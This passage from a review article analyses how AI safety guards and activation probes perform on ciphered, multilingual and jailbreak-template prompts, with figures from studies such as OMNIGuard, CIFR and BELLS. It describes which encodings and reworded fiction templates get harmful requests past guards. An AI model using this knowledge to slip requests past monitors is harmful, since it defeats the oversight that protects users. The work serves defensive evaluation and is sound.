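The other encoding to pass was mathematical bold, a set of Unicode letters that look like ordinary letters in bold type. Its results were quite different. Llama 3.1 8B refused 59% of the harmful prompts and 41% of the harmless ones, a gap of 0.18 instead of zero. Qwen2.5 7B had a gap of 0.77, close to its gap on plain text, and Tülu 3 had a gap of 0.38. Mistral 7B's gap was zero, but only because it could not read this encoding and refused everything.

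Refusal rates for harmful prompts were no longer similar either, ranging from 44% to 86% among the three models that could read mathematical bold. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the loss depends on the combination of model and encoding, but they do not know what causes it. Their result supports using a harmless control, but not the general claim that encoding destroys a model's ability to distinguish harm. The gap measured on one encoding did not predict the gap on another, even though both look almost like normal English to a person.

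The control also showed an improvement that could not be seen from refusals of harmful prompts alone. Tülu 3's developers published the model at three stages of training. Between the first and last stages, refusals of harmful look-alike prompts fell from 99% to 94%, a change that could be due to chance. Refusals of harmless ones fell from 79% to 48%, which raised the harm gap from 0.20 to 0.46. The plain gap rose by about as much, from 0.55 to 0.80, so training made the model better at distinguishing harmful from harmless encoded text, but its performance remained about as far below its performance on plain text.

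### Blocking all encoded text

One objection to this control is that a guard should flag encoded text whatever it contains. Few people have an innocent reason to send a chatbot a request in Morse code, and an operator may be willing to refuse those few in order to stop everyone else who does it. Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether this policy is wise, and object only to scoring it as if the model had recognised the harm.

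If a guard has a harm gap of zero on some encoding, its labels carry no information about harm there, and the operator's only real choice is to block all of that text or none of it. Let p be the share of encoded messages that are harmful. Blocking is the better choice if:

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

An operator who considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm should block a type of encoded message if more than one in 21 is harmful. The harmful share is probably far higher than that for ciphers inside attack templates, but it may be far lower for Base64, which turns up in source code and email. A benchmark can't be used to estimate the share in real traffic, because its designers decide how many harmful items to include.

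The policy also needs a way to detect encoded text. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes a filter that needs very little computation. It relies on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces (tokens) before a language model reads it. Because tokenizers learn their vocabulary from ordinary text, a common word gets its own token, while ciphered letters break into many short fragments. In one example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in English (4.8 characters per token) and 294 tokens in a Caesar cipher (2.1 characters per token). With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the filter flags any text that averages fewer than 2.92 characters per token.

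Zychlinski and Kainan encoded about 20,000 English prompts in five ways: Base64, binary, a Caesar cipher, leetspeak and reversed text. With the tokenizers of four well-known models, their filter separated encoded from ordinary prompts with an accuracy between 99.1% and 99.8% for each encoding. It needs no training or knowledge of the encoding, and it works on texts as short as about three tokens. That makes it attractive against unanticipated encodings, as long as they break text into short fragments, which veiled language in ordinary words would not do.

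But the accuracy measures how well the filter detects encoding, and the test has no labels for harm. The filter flags nearly all encoded text and almost no plain English, harmful or not, so its harm gap is about zero on both. It can run in front of a guard, but its high score is not evidence that the guard can read encoded text. If an operator reports one miss rate for the two together, the filter's flags will hide the guard's failure to read ciphers.

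### What such a filter costs ordinary users

The filter appears to wrongly flag few plain English prompts. For four of the five encodings, accuracy with a given tokenizer is identical, which suggests that the errors are the same ordinary prompts each time. If so, an accuracy of 99.6% with GPT-4o's tokenizer, on a test that is half ordinary prompts, means that the filter wrongly flagged about 0.8% of them. That rate ranges from 0.4% with Llama 3.2's tokenizer to 1.2% with Gemma 3's. At these rates, a service that receives a million ordinary prompts a day would block between 4,000 and 12,000 of them. The real number could be higher, because Zychlinski and Kainan chose each threshold on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, and they did not separately test source code, log files or other text that naturally splits into short tokens.

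Other languages are a bigger problem, because Chinese and Arabic have few characters per token even when unencoded, so the filter misclassifies them as ciphers. Zychlinski and Kainan add a second tokenizer, from the older GPT-2 model, which splits a single Chinese character into several tokens. This lets the filter recognize and exempt text in such scripts, but it also means the method does not cover ciphered Chinese and Arabic. They did not test languages that use the Latin alphabet but have little text online. Tokenizers tend to split those into short pieces too, so speakers of these languages, for whom guards already work worst, could face more false alarms.

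People also produce encoded text by accident. Those who switch between Russian and English keyboards sometimes type a sentence in the wrong layout, which amounts to a simple cipher. The guard model HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 26.2% of harmless requests in the wrong layout, compared with 1.6% of plain ones, even though its training data included harmless examples of this kind.

Decoding text first, as Yang and colleagues do, keeps some harmless messages from being blocked, because the operator then needs to block only text that no decoder can handle. Their harmless test prompts were all in plain text, so it is unknown how many harmless messages would get through as a result.

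## Tests on languages and encodings kept out of training

If developers train a guard on Base64, a good score on Base64 shows only that the training worked. Some researchers therefore keep some languages or encodings out of the training data and use them only in the test. How much such a test proves depends on how different the held-out text is from the text the guard was trained on. The table shows three degrees of difference, using the sentence "Water the plants".

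| Degree of novelty | Training data | Test item |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts in a known encoding | Other sentences in a Caesar shift of 3 | Zdwhu wkh sodqwv |
| New key in a known cipher family | Sentences in shifts of 3 and 4 | Bfyjw ymj uqfsyx (a shift of 5) |
| New family | Sentences in Caesar shifts only | `.-- .- - . .-. / - .... . / .--. .-.. .- -. - ...` |

A guard can pass the first test by learning which scrambled words tend to appear in harmful requests, because a shift of 3 always turns "water" into "zdwhu". Knowing those words doesn't help with a shift of 5, which turns "water" into "bfyjw". Even a small change to a known cipher can be hard. HiveTraceGuard-Pro, for example, had a 67.5% miss rate on a slightly different keyboard cipher. Testing on a new family of encodings comes closest to testing on an encoding that the guard's developers did not think of.

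Held-out languages also vary in how similar they are to the training languages. Galician is close to Spanish, so training a guard on Spanish helps it with Galician, whereas Korean is far from both Spanish and English. Developers leave a held-out language out of the labelled safety examples, but the guard's underlying language model has usually learned from plenty of ordinary text in it, so the test is less strict than "held out" suggests.

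### Thirteen training languages and 11 others

The guard in *CREST* supports 100 languages, but its developers trained it on labelled prompts in only 13. They started from XLM-R, a small language model that had learned from unlabelled text in all 100. To choose the 13, they translated a set of prompts into every language, averaged XLM-R's internal representations of the prompts in each language, and grouped languages with similar averages into eight clusters. From each cluster, they took one or two languages with plenty of text. For example, Spanish represents the cluster that contains Galician, and Arabic represents the one that contains Georgian.

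The main test covers 11 low-resource languages outside the training set. Each shares a cluster with a training language, so the test is more like trying a new key for a known cipher than a new cipher family. The table shows F1 for the larger, 0.56-billion-parameter version of the guard. English is one of its training languages.

| Test sets | English | Average of 11 held-out languages |
|---|---|---|
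| Four sets with only harmful prompts | 88.7 | 88.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.2 | 81.3 |
| JailbreakBench | 78.1 | 73.7 |
| All six | 86.3 | 84.8 |

Over all six sets, the guard loses about 1.6 points. It also does as well in French, Italian and Portuguese, which its developers left out of training, as in German and Spanish, which they included, with all five scores between 85.3 and 86.1.

However, false alarms cannot lower the score on the four sets that contain only harmful prompts. On the two sets that also contain harmless prompts, the average loss is about four points. Thai is the clearest case. On RedTeam2k, a set of 2,000 harmful prompts, F1 is higher in Thai than in English (88.4 against 82.8), which means that the guard caught about 79% of the prompts in Thai and 71% in English. On JailbreakBench, where half the prompts are harmless, F1 falls from 78.1 in English to 68.6 in Thai. A guard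 that flagged everything would get 66.7. On a set like this one:

F1 = 2 × catch rate / (1 + catch rate + false alarm rate)

If the guard caught 80% of the harmful prompts in both languages, these scores would imply a false alarm rate of 25% in English and 53% in Thai. The true catch rates may differ, but the guard evidently became more likely to flag text in Thai, and most of the resulting increase in false alarms doesn't show in the overall average.

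The developers also trained separate guards on Hindi alone and on Chinese alone, then tested each on six Indic languages and six East and Southeast Asian ones. These experiments come closer to testing a language family absent from the guard's training.

| Training language | Indic languages | East and Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Chinese | 82.7 | 85.8 |
| Both | 87.6 | 87.4 |

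Training on the wrong cluster lowers the score by less than four points. Training on the test language itself helps only slightly, if at all. In Assamese, a guard trained on Assamese scored 84.7 and one trained on Hindi scored 83.9. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained guard scored slightly higher than the Sindhi-trained one, 86.1 to 85.6. The gain from combining Hindi and Chinese is less certain, because it comes entirely from the harmful-only sets. On the Indic languages, the guard trained on Hindi and Chinese did worse than the Hindi-trained one on both sets that include harmless prompts.

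These small differences make sense if XLM-R already represents the same meaning in similar ways across languages, because a guard trained on labelled examples in one language could then recognise harmful content in the others. In that case, the test gives little evidence about how the guard would perform in a language XLM-R never learned. The figure of 100 languages refers to XLM-R's coverage, and the paper reports individual scores for far fewer.

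### Five training languages

Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *MrGuard*, split languages in a similar way. Their guard, also called MrGuard, is based on Llama 3.1 8B and writes a short explanation before its verdict. They trained it on about 30,000 English examples and 6,000 in Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. Each test set adds three languages not in the training data, such as French, Hindi and Swahili. Some, including Swahili and Korean, have no close relative among the five training languages.

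| Test set | F1, training languages | F1, held-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | 91.0 | 86.9 |
| WildChat prompts | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Aya Red-teaming | 98.2 | 98.1 |
| MultiJail | 97.4 | 96.2 |
| XSafety | 94.6 | 92.1 |

The last three sets can't be used to measure false alarms, because Yang and colleagues treat every prompt in them as unsafe. The first two contain safe prompts, but the definition of "unsafe" is very broad. In RTP-LX, a prompt counts as unsafe if its average toxicity rating is above 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. In WildChat, the cut-off is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. These broad definitions favour a guard that flags readily, and the paper gives no separate false alarm rates.

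Still, MrGuard's loss on RTP-LX is small compared with GuardReasoner's. Like MrGuard, GuardReasoner builds on Llama 3.1 8B and writes out its reasoning, but its training examples are all in English. Its F1 falls from 78.5 in MrGuard's five training languages to 61.4 in the held-out ones. A little multilingual training may therefore help a guard with languages it wasn't trained on, although the two guards also differ in their training methods.

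Yang and colleagues also mixed the MultiJail prompts with harmless text in Vietnamese, a language left out of MrGuard's training. MrGuard's average F1 fell from 96.5 to 92.4, while Llama Guard 3's fell from 77.1 to 8.7. MrGuard therefore caught far more of the mixed prompts, but every item was again harmful, so the test cannot show whether it flagged them for their harmful part or for the odd mixture of languages.

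### OMNIGuard and its 20 ciphers

Encodings are a harder test than languages, because many of them are rare in the text that language models learn from. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, used 53 human languages and 20 encodings, which they call cipher languages. Their classifier, OMNIGuard, is a kind of probe, a small neural network that takes as input the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B while that model processes a prompt. It therefore needs no second language model.

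The activations differ from layer to layer, so Verma and colleagues looked for the layer that depends least on the language of the text. They scored each one as follows:

U-Score = average similarity of a sentence to its own translation − average similarity of a sentence to the translation of a different sentence

A high score means that a layer represents sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever the language. Layer 57 of 81 scored highest. Scores were much lower for ciphers than for human languages, which suggests that the model often failed to match an enciphered sentence to its English equivalent. The calculation covered all 73 languages and ciphers, so the held-out ones had some influence on the design, although the classifier never trained on them.

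For training, the team converted 2,800 English prompts, half of them harmful, into 28 other human languages and eight ciphers. The other 12 ciphers appeared only in the test.

| | In training | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Caesar shifts | +1, +2, +4, −2, −4, −6 | +3, +5, +6, +7, −1, −3, −5, −7 |
| Other encodings | ASCII codes, hexadecimal | Base64, leetspeak, and two called "vowel" and "alphanumeric" |

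Fourteen of the 20 ciphers are Caesar shifts, and eight of the 12 held-out ciphers test only a new key. The other four are new kinds of encoding, although Base64 resembles hexadecimal in that both rewrite a text's bytes in a fixed way.

OMNIGuard's accuracy is 88.3% in human languages with plenty of text, 85.6% in those with less, and 73.1% on the ciphers. Verma and colleagues do not report the training ciphers and the held-out ones separately, but their averages allow an estimate. Accuracy over everything held out, which is 24 human languages and 12 ciphers, is 81.88%. So:

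36 × 81.88 = 24 × (average for held-out languages) + 12 × (average for held-out ciphers)

If the held-out languages average 85.6%, the same as low-resource languages in general, the held-out ciphers average about 74%. As the assumed language average rises from 84% to 88%, the cipher average falls from 78% to 70%.

The average for the eight training ciphers is less certain, because two of the published figures for OMNIGuard conflict. Its three group averages imply an overall accuracy of 82.6%, but the paper's main results give 84.9%. The same calculation matches almost exactly for all 11 of the other guards. If the 73.1% average for ciphers is right, the training ciphers average about 71%, slightly below the held-out ones, which would be strange. If the 84.9% is right, they average about 91%. The figures would agree if the 73.1% covered only the held-out ciphers, but the paper describes it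 as the average for all 20. A drop of 15 points or more on unfamiliar ciphers therefore seems more likely than no drop.

### Why Aegis-Guard Defensive comes first

Aegis-Guard Defensive has the highest accuracy on these ciphers, at 83.2%, ten points above OMNIGuard. Llama Guard 3 scores 24.7% and PolyGuard 21.3%. It would be surprising if a guard trained on English could read ciphers this well, and the make-up of the test could instead explain the high score.

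The cipher figures are averages over seven test sets. One of the guards in the comparison, based on Llama 2 and originally made for the HarmBench benchmark, flagged almost nothing. Its accuracy was close to zero on five of the sets and close to 50% on the other two. That is the pattern to expect if five sets contain only harmful prompts and the other two are about half harmless. So the table does not count harmful prompts alone, but it comes close. If a guard has the same catch rate and false alarm rate on every set, then:

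accuracy = (6 × catch rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 7

A one-point gain in the catch rate raises the score as much as a six-point cut in the false alarm rate. A program that flags everything scores about 86% and beats all 12 guards on ciphers.

Aegis-Guard Defensive could have scored 83.2% either by flagging 96.5% of all prompts, harmful or not, or by catching 80% of the harmful prompts with no false alarms. The first is much more plausible, because Bassani and Sanchez found that the same guard flagged every harmless prompt in Morse code. It also did better on the ciphers here than in low-resource human languages (76.3%), which would be odd if its accuracy depended on understanding the text. However, it does not flag every cipher. In the Joint Research Centre study, it missed half of the harmful prompts in ROT13, a shift that is not among the 14 used here.

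The same doubt applies to OMNIGuard's 73.1%, which could result from flagging 82% of all prompts, harmful or not, or from catching 69% of the harmful prompts with no false alarms. The two sets that include harmless prompts are more informative. Across all the held-out languages and ciphers combined, OMNIGuard's accuracy on these sets is 72.8% and 71.4%, while a guard that flags everything would score about 50%. But the human languages could account for the whole difference. If accuracy on them were 84% and 82%, accuracy on the ciphers could be no better than chance.

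Verma and colleagues also compared OMNIGuard with a version of PolyGuard that they had fine-tuned on the same 37 languages and ciphers. On the held-out languages and ciphers, OMNIGuard scored 81.9% and the fine-tuned PolyGuard scored 75.1%. This lead also comes entirely from the test sets that contain only harmful prompts. PolyGuard is ahead by about one point on the two sets that include harmless prompts.

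### Probes on models that have learned a cipher

The tests described so far don't change the underlying language model, so a guard may fail on a held-out cipher because the model cannot read it. Other studies use models that have learned the cipher through fine-tuning. The CIFR benchmark, from *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), is meant for companies that let customers fine-tune the companies' models. It tests whether a monitor can catch harmful requests written in a cipher that a customer's fine-tuned model has learned.

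The paper's own monitor is a linear probe on the activations of fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B. Its training data contain four encodings: ASCII codes, a letter-substitution cipher with two keys, and a scheme that hides a message in ordinary text. The test adds a third key for the substitution cipher, a variant of the hidden-text scheme, and one new family, the Polybius square, which replaces each letter with its coordinates in a grid. The test prompts also differ from the training prompts.

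The three other monitors used for comparison are the fine-tuned model judging its own input, a Claude model from Anthropic, and OpenAI's moderation filter. The table shows the share of harmful enciphered requests that each monitor caught. The last column gives the highest error rate on models fine-tuned for ordinary purposes, such as answering questions about proteins.

| Monitor | Four training encodings | New key | New variant | New family | Highest error rate, ordinary models |
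|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100% | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| Fine-tuned model | 87.4–99.9% | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% | 14.0% |
| Claude | 45.8–100% | 100% | 80.7% | 100% | 17.0% |
| Moderation filter | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 34.1% |

The last column is only a rough guide to false alarms. The benchmark also sends plain harmful requests to the ordinary models, so some of the errors may be misses. The paper describes the probe's false alarm rates as "low to moderate", and they depend on the threshold.

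The probe's 99.5% on a new family is the best result of its kind among these studies, but it has a serious weakness. In both training and testing, all the enciphered text in CIFR is harmful and all the harmless text is unenciphered. A probe that detected only that a model was decoding something would get the same scores. The comparison with the other monitors has the same problem, because Claude and the fine-tuned model were instructed to reject encoded messages. Both caught nearly everything in the visible ciphers and did worst on the hidden-text schemes, which show no obvious sign of encoding.

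The new family also resembles ASCII codes, which the probe saw in training. ASCII codes replace letters with numbers, and the Polybius square similarly replaces them with coordinates. The paper classifies both as substitution ciphers. This similarity may be why the probe did slightly better on the new family than on the new key.

### When the model cannot read the cipher

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that directly varies the model's reading ability. The paper is mainly about detecting requests for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons without flagging legitimate scientific discussion. Its probe combines evidence from several parts of a conversation, so a single alarming word is not enough to trigger it. The probe was trained only on plain text, so its training included no cipher families.

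Researchers tested a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with five ciphers, including ASCII codes, a Polybius square and a random letter substitution. The original model couldn't read any of them, and the probe's AUROC was about 60%. They then fine-tuned the model to understand each cipher and attached the same probe without retraining it. Its AUROC rose to as much as 98.85%, compared with 99.90% on plain text.

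This is the strongest evidence that transfer depends on whether the underlying model can read the text, because the probe and the ciphers stayed the same while the model changed. The inference needs harmless conversations in the same ciphers to rule out the possibility that the fine-tuned model produces higher scores for anything enciphered. The fine-tuning also aimed to get around the model's safeguards, so it may have changed more than the model's ability to read.

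At 98.85%, the probe ranks a harmful conversation below a harmless one about once in 87 pairs, compared with once in 1,000 at 99.90%. A score of 60% is a little better than chance, but surface features such as length could account for it even if the probe does not detect any of the text's meaning.

The explanation also fits the results for human languages. XLM-R had been trained on text in every language that CREST supports, and CREST performed almost as well in languages for which it had no labelled examples. Verma and colleagues looked for the same relationship in OMNIGuard by asking Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether film reviews in each language or cipher were positive or negative. OMNIGuard tended to detect harm better in the languages and ciphers where Llama did better on this task.

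The exceptions were some languages or ciphers for which the model judged the reviews at close to chance, but OMNIGuard's accuracy on harm was still fairly high. The model may have understood more than the review task measured. But a classifier can also score well on a test made up mostly of harmful prompts by flagging text it can't understand, so these exceptions are weak evidence against the explanation.

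A version of OMNIGuard for images caught at least 98.8% of harmful requests that appeared as text in images, even when the text was rotated or mirrored, but only 0.4% when the text was in Base64. All the test items were harmful, so flagging unfamiliar text would have raised the score, but the classifier evidently treated the Base64 text as harmless. The 7-billion-parameter model it was built on probably could not decode Base64 from an image.

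### Why reading is not enough

A classifier can fail even when the underlying model handles the text well. Verma and colleagues trained a version of OMNIGuard on English alone and tested it on requests rewritten as data inside short Python programs. The underlying model, Llama 3.3 70B, handles Python well, but the classifier's accuracy was close to 50%, which is chance level because half of the requests were harmless.

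After fewer than five labelled examples of the new format, accuracy rose to almost 100%. That is too few to have taught the classifier what harm is, so the activations must already have contained enough information to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Most likely, the program code around each request had shifted the activations so far that they all fell on one side of the classifier's old boundary. The improvement is uncertain evidence that the classifier detected harm, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets and it may have learned to tell the datasets apart. The initial failure is easier to interpret. The model could read this new kind of transformation, but the classifier did not recognise harm in it until it was given examples.

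CIFR has a similar result. Its probe, when trained only on plain text, detected few of the harmful requests in unfamiliar ciphers, although the models had learned to read those ciphers. Adding one cipher family to the training data greatly improved detection, and further families brought smaller gains. The poor detection after plain-text training seems to contradict the study by He and colleagues, whose probe was also trained only on plain text. Different measures may explain much of the disagreement. CIFR counts correct verdicts at a fixed threshold, and a uniform drop in scores would reduce that count but not the AUROC. Another possibility is that CIFR's probe improved because training on the first cipher family led it to treat encoding itself as a sign of harm.

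Reading ability thus seems to be necessary for transfer but not sufficient, at least for a guard with a fixed threshold. The need to read the input matters less for a probe on the generator itself, because a generator that can't read a request can't carry it out either. But a separate guard's base model may be unable to read a cipher that the generator reads fluently.

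## Red-team datasets and newly written attacks

A red-team dataset is a collection of prompts that people or language models wrote to get past a model's safeguards. It may contain attacks that the guard's developers never thought of, because the attackers chose the methods, whereas developers who hold an encoding out of training choose that encoding themselves. The dataset tests how a guard handles unforeseen attacks only if the guard hasn't been trained on them.

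Many of these prompts come from public forums, where people share attempts that worked on a chatbot. One widely used collection, In-the-Wild Jailbreak Prompts, has about 1,400 of them from 2022 and 2023. Companies also pay people to attack their models, and Anthropic published conversations from such attacks in 2022 as part of a larger collection, HH-RLHF. Language models write many of the newer sets, because a model can turn one harmful request into thousands of attacks at little cost.

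### Published attacks and training data

Guard developers need examples of attacks to train on, and published red-team sets are free and usually labelled. Most guards' training data derive from HH-RLHF, and Bassani and Sanchez note that attack templates are easy to collect from forums. Training on known attacks is sensible because real users will try them, but a test that uses the same attacks then partly measures memorization, a problem researchers call contamination. This can happen even if the guard never trained on the exact test prompts. A template is a fixed text that can hold any request, so a guard that has learned its wording may react to it whatever the request is.

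*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo et al., 2024) compared 15 defences and found that their performance varied widely with the style of attack. On unfamiliar attacks, simple baselines did about as well as many of the leading defences.

Bassani and Sanchez put their 100 harmful prompts into 84 templates from the forum collection. Developers reported training on attacks only for MD-Judge and the four Granite Guardian models. MD-Judge missed nothing, and the Granite models missed at most 8% of the prompts even when the attacker could pick the most effective template for each one. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10% on average, but each of the 100 prompts got past it in at least one template. Testers find more failures when they adapt their attacks to a particular guard than when they use a fixed set.

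This ranking changes when harmless prompts are considered. MD-Judge flagged 89% of the harmless prompts placed in the same templates and Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 8%, so their harm gaps are 0.11 and 0.82 respectively. MD-Judge appears to have learned to treat the templates themselves as a sign of harm. Bassani and Sanchez point out that some templates may be harmful whatever request they contain, in which case part of this flagging is correct.

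### The same attack in new words

To check for memorised attacks more directly, Bassani and Sanchez reworded a published template that wraps a request in fiction, but kept its logic. The original and reworded versions each have five fictional settings. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that got past each guard in at least one setting. The last column shows how many harmless prompts the guard flagged with the original wording, as a range across the five settings.

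| Guard | Harmful missed, original | Harmful missed, reworded | Harmless flagged, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0% | 29% | 92–100% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 2% | 52% | 1–100% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 9% | 97% | 0–14% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15% | 68% | 0–45% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 33% | 80% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 90% | 81% | 0% |

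Without the template's familiar words, Granite Guardian 3 2B's worst-case miss rate rose from 0.00 to 0.98, and it missed most harmful prompts in every setting. Its original score was not evidence that it recognised harm, because it also flagged every harmless prompt in the template. These results are as would be expected if the guard had learned to treat the template's wording as a sign of harm.

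The new wording may simply be harder, though, so the size of the rise does not measure memorisation. The worst-case miss rate rose for 14 of the 15 models, and the average across all 15 went from 39% to 82%. Aegis-Guard Defensive's miss rate rose almost as much as Granite Guardian 3 2B's, yet it had flagged few or none of the harmless prompts in the original template, and its developers do not report training it on attacks. The other three Granite models had the lowest miss rates on the reworded version. They should have done worse if memorised wording had been their only protection.

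Bassani and Sanchez suspect that the ShieldGemma models had also trained on this attack or similar ones, but the results on harmless prompts make that less convincing. ShieldGemma 9B flagged none of the harmless prompts in the original template. Across the settings, it missed 22% to 32% of the harmful prompts, about the same as the 28% it missed in plain text. It seems to have judged the request inside the template, at least when the template had its original wording.

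Bassani and Sanchez do not report testing harmless prompts in the reworded template, so it is unclear whether the three better Granite models recognised the harmful prompts or kept flagging most fiction. A stronger test would place both harmful and harmless requests in several rewordings of the template, and use a guard whose training data are public. If rewording lowered the guard's accuracy much more on attacks from its training data than on equally difficult new attacks, memorisation would be the likely reason.

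### Public and new prompts compared

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) looked for the same problem across whole datasets by testing ten guards on 1,445 English prompts. About 1,300 came from public sources, including JailbreakBench, the forum collection and ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new, and most present a harmful request as a professional question, for example as part of a research project or a company's security check. The listed categories do not include encoded text.

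All the guards did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that high benchmark scores may reflect overfitting or contamination, and that developers should judge guards mainly by how well they generalise.

Part of the drop comes from the make-up of the two sets. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A program that flagged nothing would therefore have an accuracy of 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a gap of 32 points with no change in ability. The published figures allow a rough correction:

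harmful prompts caught = all correct answers − harmless prompts passed

The last two columns of the table apply this formula, assuming that each guard passes harmless prompts at the same rate in both sets.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public (estimate) | Harmful caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
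| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Nemotron v3 | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point gap almost disappears when only harmful prompts are compared, because it caught about a fifth of them in both sets. Qwen3Guard's gap remains large, since it caught about 91% of the public harmful prompts but between 29% and 36% of the new ones, however it classified the 10 new harmless prompts.

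Either contamination or the choice of new prompts could explain that drop. The new prompts are subtler than the public ones, and some would be reasonable questions from an honest person, such as a published example about how a supplier can get access to a database. The annotators agreed closely on the labels (0.89, where 1 is perfect), but a guard may allow such a question because its standard of harm is different. Young acknowledges that the study cannot prove contamination, and that its new prompts may favour styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed.

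The size of the drop is also a poor basis for choosing a guard, because a guard that answered at random would have no drop. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and passed only 66% of the harmless ones.

The test set-up also affected the results. An unsuitable instruction format can apparently lower a guard's score as much as a new attack can. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven instruction formats, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one point. Nemotron v3 answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6% of cases.

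### The BELLS proposal

A year earlier, Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024) at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a research organisation in Paris, had proposed a way to keep tests ahead of training data. *BELLS* described tests for "emerging failures", meant to estimate how well a guard catches problems that its developers did not know about. Each test would be small and cover one recent kind of failure, drawn from new papers, online forums or reports of security flaws. Independent testers would keep some tests private, and new tests would replace those that had become familiar.

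These sources are public, so the tests would cover recent attacks rather than unseen ones. A developer who reads the same papers and forums could train on the attacks first. The private tests and constant additions reduce this problem, but they need continued funding. Dorn and colleagues did not build the emerging-failure tests. The one test they released covers misconduct by an AI agent playing text adventure games.

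### The 2025 results

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) presented the first full benchmark of guards under the BELLS name. The benchmark used 330 plain harmful prompts in 11 categories of harm, 330 harmless prompts and 330 borderline ones. It also included more than 5,000 attacks made from these prompts, in three families. Syntactic attacks change the characters, with encodings such as Base64 and ROT13, reversed text or inserted symbols. Narrative attacks place the request in a template, and generative attacks use another language model to rewrite the request.

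The tests compared five products for screening prompts with six general-purpose models. The general models received only a short instruction to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The overall score gives equal weight to detection and to avoiding false alarms:

BELLS score = ¼ × attacks caught + ¼ × plain harmful prompts caught + ½ × (1 − false alarm rate)

| System | Plain harmful caught | Attacks caught | Plain harmless flagged | BELLS score |
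|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo (Nvidia) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard (ProtectAI) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit (WhyLabs) | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
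| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

(The paper's main results have the headings of the two detection columns the other way round. Its breakdown by category shows that this must be a mistake, because LLM Guard caught no plain harmful prompts at all in nine of the 11 categories.)

All six general models rank above all five products, and Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that detecting misuse depends more on general ability than on special training. The evidence for this is weaker than the ranking suggests. NeMo is itself a general model, GPT-3.5, with a longer instruction. Prompt Guard and LLM Guard look for signs of an attack, so they were unlikely to catch plain harmful requests. On the attacks alone, NeMo, Lakera Guard and LLM Guard all beat DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large. Mariaccia and colleagues also used GPT-4 to help label the prompts, which they acknowledge may have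 given it a slight advantage.

A fairer comparison is with Llama Guard 4 12B, a harmful-content classifier that was tested only on the plain prompts. It caught about 63% of the harmful prompts on average across the categories, while the general models caught between 75% and 86%.

The specialised products often failed completely on the syntactic family, which includes the encodings. The paper singles out LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, which did well on some elaborate attacks but failed on Base64. The overall figures are consistent with this. Syntactic attacks make up 19% of the weight in the "attacks caught" column, so a system that missed them all could still reach 81%, and LLM Guard reached 79.9%. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4 must have caught at least 31% of the syntactic attacks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least 46%.

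These are minimum figures for a mixture of encodings and simpler changes. The BELLS score counts false alarms only on plain prompts, so it does not show whether the models could tell harmful from harmless encoded text.

### BELLS-O

Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) expanded the benchmark to 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. They wrote some of the prompts themselves, took others from public datasets and generated the rest with a language model. Their first run showed that new prompts can be contaminated too. A small Mistral model caught about 97% of the harmful prompts, far more than any other system, but an uncensored Mistral model had written some of those prompts. After another model rephrased the 380 generated prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other score changed much. Those 380 are about a third of the 1,100 harmful prompts, so its score on them probably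 fell by around nine points.

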